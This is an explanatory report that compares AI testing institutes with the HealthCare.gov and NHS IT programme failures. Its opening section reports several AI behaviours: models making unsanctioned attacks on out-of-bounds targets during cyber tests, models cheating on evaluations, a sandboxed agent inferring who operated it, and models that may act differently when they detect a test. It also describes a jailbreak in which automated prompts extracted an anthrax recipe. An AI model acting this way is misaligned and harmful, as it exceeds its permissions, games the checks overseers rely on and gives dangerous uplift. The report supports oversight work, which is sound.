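# What government IT failures imply for public AI testing institutes

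## Public AI testing institutes and how governments buy technology

A public AI testing institute is a state body that measures what advanced AI models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies. They focus mostly on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so an institute usually has to ask the developer for access.

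Governments have a poor record with technology. HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, broke down at its launch in October 2013. The NHS National Programme for IT, which set out in 2002 to give patients in England electronic health records, fell years behind schedule before ministers decided to dismantle it. Such failures raise the question of whether governments can test the most advanced AI. The answer depends largely on what testing involves in practice and how closely it resembles the buying and building of software that went wrong before.

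### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a designed test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports an evaluation it ran on a new OpenAI model before its public release.

In early August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Developers had seen similar incidents. The institute therefore tested whether GPT-6 Astra, when told only to complete a cyber exercise, would also attack out-of-bounds targets. It was particularly interested in supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker corrupts software or a service that the intended target relies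 on.

The testers needed OpenAI's permission to start any of this. Testers call this permission pre-release access, and it usually rests on a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what each side intends to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported at the end of 2025 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had all made such commitments. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American testing centre, the American agreements cover access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. Testers need the waiver because most developers forbid ordinary customers to do this. UK AISI had even more access to GPT-6 Astra. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity,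 to see what the model would attempt without them.

The testers needed a way to count instances of the conduct that worried them without giving the model access to the internet again. They used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole setting of the exercise, so no attack reached a real system. The drawback is that a model may behave differently if it picks up signs of a simulation. UK AISI separately researches whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

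Other questions need other designs. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, written when they were the institute's director and chief technology officer, describe three methods:

- automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick reading of its abilities;
- red-teaming, in which specialists in a threat attack the model or work through a scenario with it in depth;
- human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials and measure whether people such as novices get further with a harmful task when they have the model's help.

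Testing cyber skill often requires a purpose-built practice network, or cyber range. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both models found a way into a simulated company network, even though its design had passed a security review and nobody had planted a way in.

A tester's computing budget can change the result of a test. Many tests cap how much computation a model may use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A tester with a small computing budget may therefore mistakenly report that a model cannot do something it can do. The computers also have to be secure. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and the agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who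 was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. After the summer's accident the institute changed its testing protocols, and in October it published an account of its security changes and the remaining work.

Expert red-teaming is the part of testing that depends most on individual people. GPT-6 Astra's filters were off, so testers had no safeguards to break, but when the safeguards themselves are being tested, testers try to break them. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts do this, in an article The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a step-by-step recipe. The safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot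 at the time had lasted about six hours. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Analysis means examining what the model did as well as its score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can pass a task without having the skill the task was meant to measure. The analysts compared GPT-6 Astra with two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and found that it made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than either. This is good evidence that Astra behaved worse than the earlier models under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often the public version would make such attacks, because the filters were off and the setting was artificial.

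The institute sends its findings to the developer, who tries to fix the problem and reports back. It also publishes a version, in this case a short article and a technical report, but withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. It can publish quickly, as in April 2026, when it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. The institute does not issue certificates, and Ilott and Leung say explicitly that it never endorses a model as safe.

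### Three institutes and their powers

UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and cannot compel anyone. Its founding document, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Ilott and Leung wrote in late 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but nearly two years later developers could still decline to take part.

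An institute that tests models at developers' invitation can lose access to them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Later that month, Kelly relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that neither company would give the institute its next models. Those reports seem too sweeping, at least for OpenAI. The GPT-6 Astra findings came out three days later, and the December tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran with the cyber safeguards disabled, which is hard to arrange without the developer's help.

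About 250 people work at the institute, of whom somewhat more than 100 are researchers and engineers. The total comes from a spring 2026 advertisement, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, for a senior post overseeing recruitment, personnel, finance, buildings and security engineering. On its website, the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times article's figure of roughly 100 employees therefore fits only the technical group. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a financial year, and the Treasury added a further £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

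The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, especially Chinese ones, and chairs a task force on AI testing whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

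CAISI cannot require an American developer to hand over a model. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, as well as earlier agreements that the government renegotiated. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

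The US centre is also far smaller than its British counterpart. An Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny", without giving a headcount, and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The story also says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress have been asking since August why reports on the safety of certain systems stopped appearing, but NIST still lists new output from the centre, including draft guidance on uplift studies that is open for public comment until February 2027.

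The European AI Office is a regulator that can also test models. The European Commission created it by a decision of January 2024 and placed it inside its own digital department. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and may evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may lawfully refuse to work with the British and American institutes, but refusing the Commission can be expensive. The Office started with about €46.5 million, and in 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff across all its work, including model testing. The right to inspect a model is of limited use unless the Office has people who know how to test one.

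### How a government acquires technology

A government that needs a technical capability has roughly four ways to get it. It can hire people to do the work, as UK AISI does when it recruits researchers from AI companies. It can buy a finished product, such as laptops or cloud computing. It can commission a custom system, as the United States did with HealthCare.gov. Or it can support an outside body that does the work under its own name.

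Testing institutes already combine their own work with work from outside. UK AISI does its own laboratory work and offers more than £15 million in grants to external researchers. CAISSI gets some of its tests from other organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that is meant to help federal agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale and the research groups METR, RAND and SecureBio share private benchmarks or data with CAISSI under research agreements. In the usual American form of these agreements, the government may contribute staff, equipment and data but no money, so they are closer to joint projects than to purchases.

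Governments buy and commission work through procurement, the rules and steps for choosing suppliers and signing contracts. A central choice is who bears the risk that the work costs more than expected. Suppose a supplier expects a job to cost £10 million and wants £1 million in profit. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays £11 million for an agreed result, whatever the supplier spends, so if costs rise to £15 million, the supplier loses £4 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs plus a fee, so the same overrun leaves it with a £16 million bill if officials agree to raise the contract's cost ceiling.

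Fixed prices suit things a buyer can describe exactly in advance, such as 500 laptops or a set of 1,000 chemistry questions in a given format. They work badly for exploratory work because officials cannot yet say what they need, so a supplier will tend to add a margin for the uncertainty or charge for each later change, and may refuse a fixed price. Cost reimbursement lets the work begin, but it gives the supplier less reason to economise and requires officials who can tell necessary expenses from wasteful ones.

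Large systems are also hard to assemble. One company may build the login page of a public website, another the database and a third the link to the tax records. Each part may pass its own tests while the whole fails as soon as real users arrive. The systems integrator, which can be a contractor or the government itself, is responsible for making the parts work together. Problems arise when nobody has clearly taken the job, or when the integrator lacks the skill to do it.

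That skill is in-house expertise, the technical skill of a body's own employees. With enough of it, a public body becomes an informed buyer, one that can specify, judge and reject a supplier's work. For example, an informed institute that had paid for a benchmark of hacking tasks would run the tasks, read the transcripts, notice that models were passing by finding the answer file, and send the benchmark back. Without that expertise, it would publish the scores and miss the problem. CAISI is supposed to provide this kind of judgement to other parts of government. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI models when they are bought.

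Supplier lock-in occurs when replacing a supplier would cost too much or take too long. A hospital whose patient records are in one company's proprietary format may keep paying for poor software for years because moving the records would cost more than putting up with it. An institute could become locked in the same way if all its tests ran only on one contractor's platform. UK AISI is at less risk of this because it wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released the code for anyone to use. It depends instead on the developers, because only they can supply the models.

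There are three main views on what the record of government IT implies for AI testing. The first is that governments should do the testing themselves, because the failures came largely from a lack of in-house expertise and an institute is a way to build it. The second is that governments should leave most testing to third-party auditors, private or non-profit testers that are neither the developer nor the government, and only oversee them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund such testers and protect their independence. The third is that large IT projects are the wrong comparison, since an institute produces measurements and advice, not a system that millions of people have to use on the day it opens.

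## How HealthCare.gov failed and was repaired

The Affordable Care Act, which became law in March 2010, required every US state to have a marketplace for private health insurance by 1 January 2014. States could build their own, and the federal government had to run a marketplace for the rest, with HealthCare.gov as its website. The job of building the federal marketplace went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in the Department of Health and Human Services that runs the main public health insurance programmes.

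The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the project's central contracts in *Healthcare.gov* (GAO 2014). The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to reconstruct five years of decisions (HHS OIG 2016).

### What the site had to do

A visitor had to create an account, prove who they were, fill in an application, find out whether they qualified for a subsidy or for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), compare plans and choose one. Three systems did most of the work behind the pages:

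- The identity system created accounts and checked who people were. CMS wanted it to serve several of its programmes, not only this one.
- The marketplace system was the core. It had to decide eligibility, manage the plans that insurers offered and handle payments to the insurers.
- The data hub passed questions to other bodies. It asked the Social Security Administration to confirm an applicant's number, the Department of Homeland Security about citizenship or immigration status, and other federal and state agencies whether the person already had cover.

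CGI Federal built the marketplace system, QSSI built the hub and the identity system, and Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

In July 2010 a small team of technical experts from HHS and the White House launched a simpler site, where people could browse health plans but not buy one or apply for a subsidy. It took three months, cost about $17 million and ran smoothly. Staff later told the HHS inspector general's office that this early success may have led them to underestimate how hard the full site would be to build.

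### Requirements that kept changing

In 2010 the department's leaders thought that as few as eight states might use the federal marketplace. Thirty-six did, and CMS did not have the final count until early 2013. A new office in the department ran the project for ten months before it moved to CMS in January 2011. CMS then put the policy staff in one division and the technical staff in another.

CMS ordered the marketplace system and the hub in September 2011, before it knew how many people either would serve and before it had finished writing the rules the software would have to apply. When states objected to a policy, CMS sometimes revised it, which could change the specification. Decisions were slowed until June 2012 because the Supreme Court might have struck down part of the law. CMS settled some points, such as the use of a single streamlined Medicaid application, as late as June 2013.

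The developers used agile, a method in which a team builds and tests software in short bursts, often two weeks long. This lets coding start on some parts while others are still undecided, but the team needs its goals to stay fixed during each burst. CGI Federal's managers said that CMS often changed the goals halfway through. They also said that CMS redesigned the user interface after months of work, to match another part of the system.

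The trouble with the site's database reflects badly on both CMS and CGI Federal. In January 2012 CMS ordered CGI Federal to use a database product from MarkLogic, although CGI Federal had warned that its staff had little experience with it. Staff at both organizations blamed the product for problems throughout the rest of the build. QSSI used the same product for the hub without those problems because it hired enough people who knew it. Staff at CMS and MarkLogic said CGI Federal never hired enough people with that experience.

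### Sixty contracts and no integrator

CMS eventually had about 60 contracts connected with the marketplace and awarded 55 of them under existing agreements. For the marketplace system, only 16 pre-approved companies could bid. Four did, and CMS judged only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. GAO considered this route reasonable because a full competition would have taken longer, but it objected that CMS never wrote the acquisition strategy the department required to identify a purchase's risks and plan for them. Officials admitted that the agency had not been writing these strategies for any of its major IT purchases.

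With so many suppliers, the project needed a systems integrator. From 2011 onwards, advisers raised the idea of hiring one, but CMS's technical leaders believed the agency was already doing the job itself. Few of its staff had experience of integrating a project this large, and the leadership never set out what the role involved. As a result, QSSI wrongly assumed that people could browse plans without an account, and sized the identity system for far less traffic than it got. CMS was planning a browsing tool called "anonymous shopper", but even that would have required an account.

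The project also had no clear leader. When HHS OIG asked staff which division was in charge, they named four different ones, and several people named posts that were empty. Seven people held one director-level post during the five-year review period. In late 2011, the White House's chief information officer recommended appointing a single chief executive for the project. In early 2013, CMS gave the lead to its chief operating officer, who already had a large job, but never formally announced the change.

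### What the contracts cost

The two main orders were cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, a form of cost reimbursement. GAO accepted that this may have been a reasonable choice when so much was undecided, but such contracts need close supervision, which CMS did not provide. For example, the orders required a plan for checking the quality of the work, but when CMS staff found a copy in June 2014, they knew of nobody who had used it.

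In autumn 2012 a newly assigned contract monitor noticed that CGI Federal's reports left out its burn rate, or how fast it was spending money. The monitor asked about it and uncovered a large overrun. On about 40 occasions, CMS staff with no authority to change the contract had approved extra work, totaling more than $30 million.

| Contract | Starting figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
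| Marketplace system (CGI Federal) | $55.7 million committed, September 2011 | $209.6 million committed, February 2014 | GAO |
| Data hub (QSSI) | $29.9 million committed, September 2011 | $84.5 million committed, February 2014 | GAO |
| Six key contracts together | $464 million estimated value | $824 million estimated value, early 2014 | HHS OIG |

New and changing requirements drove most of the cost growth. CGI Federal said that CMS told it to buy about $60 million of software and hardware that another contractor was supposed to provide. The fixed fee that CGI Federal could earn also rose, from about $3.4 million under the original order to more than $13.2 million by February 2014, because CMS negotiated a further fee each time it added work.

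Other published totals for the whole project are much larger. The Washington Examiner's *Feds* reported $1.7 billion, the estimated value of all 60 contracts, but HHS OIG notes that some of those contracts were not solely for the marketplace. According to GAO, CMS had committed $840 million to the site and its supporting systems by March 2014.

### Warnings, missed reviews and the launch

Under CMS's review process, a governance board was supposed to approve the systems at four points before work moved on, but GAO found no evidence that the board ever gave its approval. The last review, of whether the marketplace system was ready to operate, slipped from March to September 2013. CMS then held only part of it, because the developers were still building and testing. By March 2013, CMS had estimated in its documents that only 65% of the marketplace system and 75% of the hub would be ready by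 September.

HHS OIG counted 18 detailed written warnings to CMS between July 2011 and July 2013. CMS had paid for many of these warnings itself. It hired TurningPoint Global Solutions to review the build, and the firm wrote 11 scathing reports. In February 2013 TurningPoint found a high number of defects in CGI Federal's code, and in April it listed poor capacity planning among the top ten risks. Only technical staff saw these reports. The consultancy McKinsey reviewed the project's management at about the same time, and only senior officials saw its recommendations. Independent testers therefore found real faults months before the launch, but their work changed very little. An AI testing institute's findings are likewise only as useful as the response of the people who receive them.

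The first public sign of trouble should have come in July 2013, when CGI Federal was due to deliver a simple tool that would let people create accounts before enrolment opened. It came late, and CMS found 105 defects in it. In August CMS sent CGI Federal a letter threatening to withhold part of its fee, but withdrew it a day later because CMS's chief operating officer preferred to work with the company towards the deadline. That month the agency raised its technical staff on the project from 51 to 111. Until then it had left out its chief technology officer, its chief information officer and most of its technical division, so at least some of the expertise the project lacked was already available within the agency.

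Parts of the site arrived too late for anyone to complete an end-to-end test, which follows a user's application through every system. On 26 September a limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS officials immediately asked Terremark to double the computing capacity in 72 hours, which the company did, partly by renting planes to bring in equipment. On 27 September the head of CMS signed an authorisation to operate that was provisional and limited to six months because security testing was incomplete.

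CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law fixed the launch date, but the department had chosen 1 October itself and the law only required coverage to begin by 1 January. Others feared that a late launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

On 1 October 2013 the site had 250,000 simultaneous users, about five times the expected number, and outages began within two hours. Six people managed to choose a plan that day. The federal government shut down that morning for lack of funding, which left the key CMS offices with about a third of their staff for 16 days.

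HealthCare.gov failed because of bad software as well as the heavy traffic that officials first blamed. The identity system failed first, and engineers also had to log in through it, so they could not see the faults in the systems behind it. When they got through, they found that the marketplace system sometimes queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that should have needed one or two queries. Each query also retrieved far more data than necessary.

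### The repair

Three weeks after the launch, the department announced new leadership for the repair. Jeffrey Zients, a former management consultant and White House budget official, led it (Nextgov, *The Biggest News in the Healthcare.gov Report*, 2013). The government's chief technology officer recruited a small group of engineers and managers from technology firms. CMS made QSSI the systems integrator and moved the main command centre from CGI Federal's offices in Virginia to QSSI's in Maryland.

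The newcomers' first problem was that nobody could see how the whole site was performing. Each contractor monitored only its own system, and a member of the outside team said they often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS bought tools that tracked the systems together. Managers met twice a day to decide what to fix next and assigned work by skill, regardless of which company or agency a person came from. The team considered starting again but decided to correct the existing code, which would be much quicker. Meanwhile, CMS hired separate groups of developers to begin building replacements for three components in case the originals failed again.

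The department promised that the site would work smoothly for the "vast majority" of users by the end of November. CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013), published on 1 December, lists more than 400 software fixes and these changes:

- Average response time fell from eight seconds in late October to under one second.
- The error rate fell from about 6% in October to about 0.75%.
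- The site was available 42.9% of the time in the week to 2 November and 95.1% in the week to 30 November.

According to CMS's *A Better HealthCare.gov and Improved Enrollment Experience* (2013), the error rate measures how often a page times out or fails, so a person who loads many pages has many chances to hit an error. If an application took 30 pages and errors occurred at random, about 84% of applicants would hit at least one error at a 6% error rate, and about 20% would at 0.75%.

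CMS's own estimate was similar. An official said on 1 December that about 80% of users could now complete the process, according to MDedge's *Feds make significant progress on HealthCare.gov*. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *HealthCare.gov Headaches Continue* (2013) called the progress report's claims unsubstantiated and a 20% failure rate unacceptable. California Healthline's *White House* reported that the site had also missed a half-second response-time target.

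Enrolment is harder to dispute than the performance figures, which CMS produced itself. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan through the site by 28 December, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014. On the last day to sign up for January coverage, the site had 49,156 simultaneous users, close to the 50,000 that CMS had said it could handle. When it was full, visitors went into an online waiting room.

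The site was usable by then, but far from finished. In February 2014 its systems could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches between applications and government records. In March the identity system failed again, making people wait up to 45 minutes, and CMS was still processing payments to insurers manually. The next enrolment period, which began in November 2014, went much better. HHS OIG reports no system outages and a median login time of 3.2 seconds, down from 18.5 in the first period. By then the government had founded the US Digital Service, a unit of technologists that grew out of the rescue.

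### Which suppliers stayed

HealthCare.gov improved most while its original suppliers were still doing much of the work. CGI Federal worked on the repair throughout October and November 2013. In January 2014, CMS hired Accenture to replace CGI Federal, which kept the lead until the end of February and then supported Accenture through March. QSSI had a bigger role after the crisis, although its identity system had been the first part to fail.

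This is fairly strong evidence that poor direction had been holding the suppliers back. CGI Federal made the same argument to GAO, saying its code had reflected unstable requirements and improved quickly once they settled. However, outside engineers, new hardware and the full attention of the White House all arrived at the same time, so the effect of better direction is hard to isolate.

CGI Federal also did poor work. When CMS staff inspected its operation in August 2013, they found developers changing code without documenting it and building on outdated versions. The hub, which QSSI built for the same agency, generally worked at launch. But CMS had given QSSI a prototype and a much clearer specification, so comparing the two projects does not show how much of the difference was due to the supplier.

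Costs kept growing after CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture. CMS estimated Accenture's contract at $91 million in January 2014 and had committed more than $175 million by June. CMS had again signed a contract before fully defining what it wanted, this time for the part of the system that pays insurers. New requirements explain much of the increase, but CMS acknowledged that about $30 million was for work in the original scope.

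CGI Federal lost very little money. The fees CMS refused to pay came to only about $267,000, roughly 2% of the $12.5 million in fees it paid the company, because its staff struggled to separate the hours spent correcting defects from other work. A later audit, HHS OIG's *CMS Did Not Identify All Federal Marketplace Contract Costs*, found that the agency had not properly validated even that amount.

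### The causes

The auditors established these causes:

- Nobody had clear authority over the whole project, which HHS OIG considered the most critical failing.
- CMS signed contracts before it knew what it needed, and kept changing its mind until months before the launch.
- No organisation effectively did the integrator's job.
- CMS supervised its contractors poorly, under contracts that left the government with the risk of higher costs.
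- CMS skipped or cut short its reviews, and launched without a full end-to-end test.
- Managers resisted bad news and held to the planned date.

Commentators and people who worked on the project added others, which the audits do not establish:

- Downsizing Government's *The Failed HealthCare.gov Launch* stresses that CGI Federal had made earlier missteps with the department and that CMS did not check the main database of past performance. HHS OIG also criticises the thin check, but says only that it may have affected the choice of contractor and the results.
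- The same commentary blames the type of contract for the rising costs, whereas GAO puts more weight on changing requirements and weak oversight.
- Several CMS officials who joined after the launch thought the project's difficulty was as much to blame as its management.
- A broader claim is that the government lacked enough skilled technologists of its own, which one case cannot settle without comparisons across many projects.

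## How the NHS National Programme for IT was bought and dismantled

England's National Health Service (NHS) consists of many separate bodies. NHS trusts, each with its own board, run hospitals, mental health services and ambulances, and general practitioners (GPs) run local practices. Until 2002 these bodies mostly bought their own computer systems from hundreds of suppliers. Even two GP practices with the same software usually could not share a patient's record.

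Ministers launched the National Programme for IT in June 2002, aiming to give every patient in England an electronic care record by 2010. The Department of Health believed that local buying had been poor value and that only central buying could produce an integrated national system, so it set up a unit to do the buying. In 2005 the unit became an agency called NHS Connecting for Health.

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, examined the programme three times and changed its view. In *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), it commended the department's quick purchasing and tight control. In its 2011 report of the same title, it concluded that the £2.7 billion spent by then on care records systems was not value for money.

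### The plan

The programme had three main layers:

- N3, a broadband network linking about 18,000 NHS sites;
- the Spine, a central data service that would hold a summary record for each patient, control who could log in and carry messages between other systems;
- local care records systems, which would hold each patient's full history and which hospitals, clinics and GPs would use every day.

It also included an electronic service for booking hospital appointments. The department later added others, such as digital storage of X-rays and scans.

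To buy the local systems, the department divided England into five regions, each with roughly 7 to 13 million people, and signed a ten-year contract with one main supplier for each. BT won London, Fujitsu the South, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) the North West and West Midlands. Accenture won both the North East and the region covering the East of England and the East Midlands. The five contracts came to about £5 billion. Each supplier was also the systems integrator for its region and had to find the software itself.

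The department split the work so that more companies could bid and another supplier could step in if one failed. The split gave less protection than it seemed to, because the regional suppliers got their main software from other companies. Accenture and CSC relied on iSOFT, which was developing a system called Lorenzo, and BT and Fujitsu relied on IDX. Five regions therefore depended on two software developers from the start.

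### Fast contracts with tough terms

The department sent bidders its final specification on 1 May 2003 and signed the first regional contracts on 8 December. It took less than a year to award all eight main contracts, including those for the network, the Spine and the booking service, when awarding the contract for a single large privately financed public project took 27 months on average. The department kept at least two bidders in each contest until the end, and the winners' final bids were £6.8 billion lower in total than their first ones.

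The NHS suppliers worked for fixed prices, unlike HealthCare.gov's main contractors. The agency paid them only when a system was installed and working, apart from some advances for development. A supplier that missed a key date had to pay money into a separate account and could earn it back by catching up. The suppliers' parent companies gave guarantees of £50 million to £500 million, depending on the contract.

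These terms held spending down. By March 2006 the agency had spent £654 million on the original contracts, less than half of the £1,448 million it had expected, because it did not have to pay suppliers that were late. But the terms could not make the suppliers able to deliver. The contracts set dates only for the first of three phases, and the National Audit Office noted in 2006 that nobody had an engineering basis for setting the later dates.

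The department also took on the risk that trusts would refuse the new systems. The contracts assumed that every trust would eventually take them, and if one refused, the department had to compensate the supplier. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) puts these payments at £36.1 million by March 2008, most of which the department could deduct from later bills if the installations went ahead. The chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines the auditors' findings, called the arrangement worrying in the committee's *IT in the NHS report* (2009). The payments were small for a programme of this size, but the department had promised suppliers the cooperation of trusts it did not fully control.

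### Systems the hospitals had not chosen

The department did consult some NHS staff before it bought anything. It received about 190 responses to a draft specification, and some 400 clinicians and IT managers helped to refine it. It left wider engagement until most of the buying was over, partly because it feared raising expectations that it could not meet and partly because it was short of resources. By then a hospital had few options left:

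1. The department had written the specification and signed the contracts. Trusts had no contract with the companies that would supply their systems.
2. The regional supplier chose the software and could change it. Hospitals in the South were due to get IDX's product until April 2005, when Fujitsu replaced it with Millennium, made by Cerner. BT also switched its London hospitals to Millennium in 2007.
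3. A trust that wanted a different system generally had to find the money itself.
4. The trust's board still decided when to install the system, so a reluctant trust could wait.

Trusts had good reasons to wait, because the early versions offered little to doctors and nurses and preparing for an installation took about a year. Hospitals also differed widely. One in Oxfordshire had been using seven separate pathology systems. A supplier that got its product working in one hospital had to adapt it again for the next, and was not paid while it did so.

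Staff generally supported the aim but were less keen on the programme itself. In a 2007 survey, 67% of nurses and 62% of doctors thought the new systems would improve patient care. But in surveys by the research firm Medix, the share of GPs who were enthusiastic about the programme fell from 56% to 26% in the two years to early 2006, and the share of other doctors fell from 75% to 45%.

GPs got more choice because their 2004 contract gave them a right to it. They objected when the regional suppliers offered them only two systems, and in March 2006 the department announced plans to fund systems from a wider list of approved suppliers. The department did not let hospitals build on their existing systems until the end of 2009.

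### How four suppliers became two

Accenture was the first supplier to leave. A supplier whose software was late had to keep paying its developers while little money came in, and Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses on its NHS work. CSC took over both of Accenture's contracts in 2007, which gave CSC three of the five regions.

The department terminated Fujitsu's contract in May 2008, after ten months of negotiation over what the company had agreed to build. Fujitsu wanted more money for what it called new requirements, while the department said most of them were corrections needed to make the system fit for purpose. The specification had to suit 42 hospital trusts in the South, which probably left a lot of room for disagreement about what the fixed price covered.

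The department had paid Fujitsu £71 million of a £1,104 million contract, and eight hospital trusts were using its system. The trusts had to keep using it because removing it would have put patients at risk. Fujitsu was no longer bound by the old prices, so its maintenance charges doubled. It received £80 million in the 12 months before BT took over.

Before choosing a replacement, the department asked hospital trusts in the South which system they wanted. CSC's was the most common choice, and the department's first estimates also showed it as the cheapest. But the department chose BT, because only BT had experience of running Millennium. CSC's system, Lorenzo, might not have served the hospitals well. In November 2009 it had 3,128 known defects, against a contractual limit of 700.

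### Bargaining with BT and CSC

The department now had two suppliers, neither of which it could easily replace. In London it cut the number of hospital trusts due to get a system from 31 to 15, and dropped 1,243 GP practices and the ambulance service. BT's price fell by only £73 million, or about 7%, to £948 million, partly because the remaining hospitals were to get systems better suited to their needs, which raised the average cost of each system by at least 18%.

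In the South the department had no market prices to compare with BT's offer of £278 million to take over the eight working sites. It hired the consultancy Gartner to check the offer and negotiated a £40 million reduction, so the outside expertise was worth paying for. It did less well on RiO, a records system for mental health and community services, agreeing to pay about £9 million a site. NHS bodies outside the programme had bought the same systems for under £2 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). BT's price included running the systems until October 2015, so the comparison may not be exact.

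The department could not tell the auditors how much it had paid for each care records system, which an informed buyer would have known before renegotiating.

The department's position was weakest with CSC, because neither side had kept its promises. CSC had installed Lorenzo in only a few hospitals, but the department had promised to make 160 trusts available to take the system and could not. In 2011 the department admitted to the Public Accounts Committee that ending the contract might cost more than completing it. It also paid CSC £200 million in advance in April 2011.

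When the Public Accounts Committee published *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* in 2013, the department expected only 22 trusts to take Lorenzo. CSC's contracts, originally worth £3.1 billion, were still likely to cost about £2.2 billion. Lorenzo accounted for £572 million of that, or £26 million for each trust. Computer Weekly's *NPfIT legacy* reports that MPs heard that one reason for paying CSC was to avoid another legal dispute like the one with Fujitsu. The Fujitsu dispute had already cost the department £31.5 million in legal fees over four years. IT Pro later cited a newspaper report that Fujitsu had won £700 million, but neither side had confirmed this.

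### What the programme delivered

The original plan was to install care records systems everywhere by the end of 2007 and add the remaining features by 2010. The National Audit Office counted these systems in March 2011:

| Type of body | Planned in 2003–04 | Still under contract, March 2011 | Installed by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
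| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Of the 19 hospital trusts, eight were in London, seven in the South and four in CSC's area. Two of the London installations predated the programme. The table leaves out the older systems that CSC installed as a stopgap in 25 hospital trusts and 15 mental health trusts. It also counts a system as installed even if many of its features were missing. For example, no London hospital yet had the third version of Millennium, which was to provide most of the functions the department had ordered.

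### What it cost

By March 2011 the department and the NHS had spent £6.4 billion on the programme. Care records systems cost £2.7 billion, including £1.8 billion paid to suppliers and £0.9 billion that local NHS bodies spent installing them. National systems cost £2.0 billion to deliver, and local bodies spent a further £0.9 billion running them. Central management cost £0.8 billion.

Published totals for the whole programme vary far more, mainly because they count different things:

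| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| £6.2 billion | Contracts signed in 2003 and 2004 | The original central contracts only |
| £12.4 billion | National Audit Office, 2006 | Those contracts, later additions, other central costs and £3.4 billion of local NHS costs, to 2013–14 |
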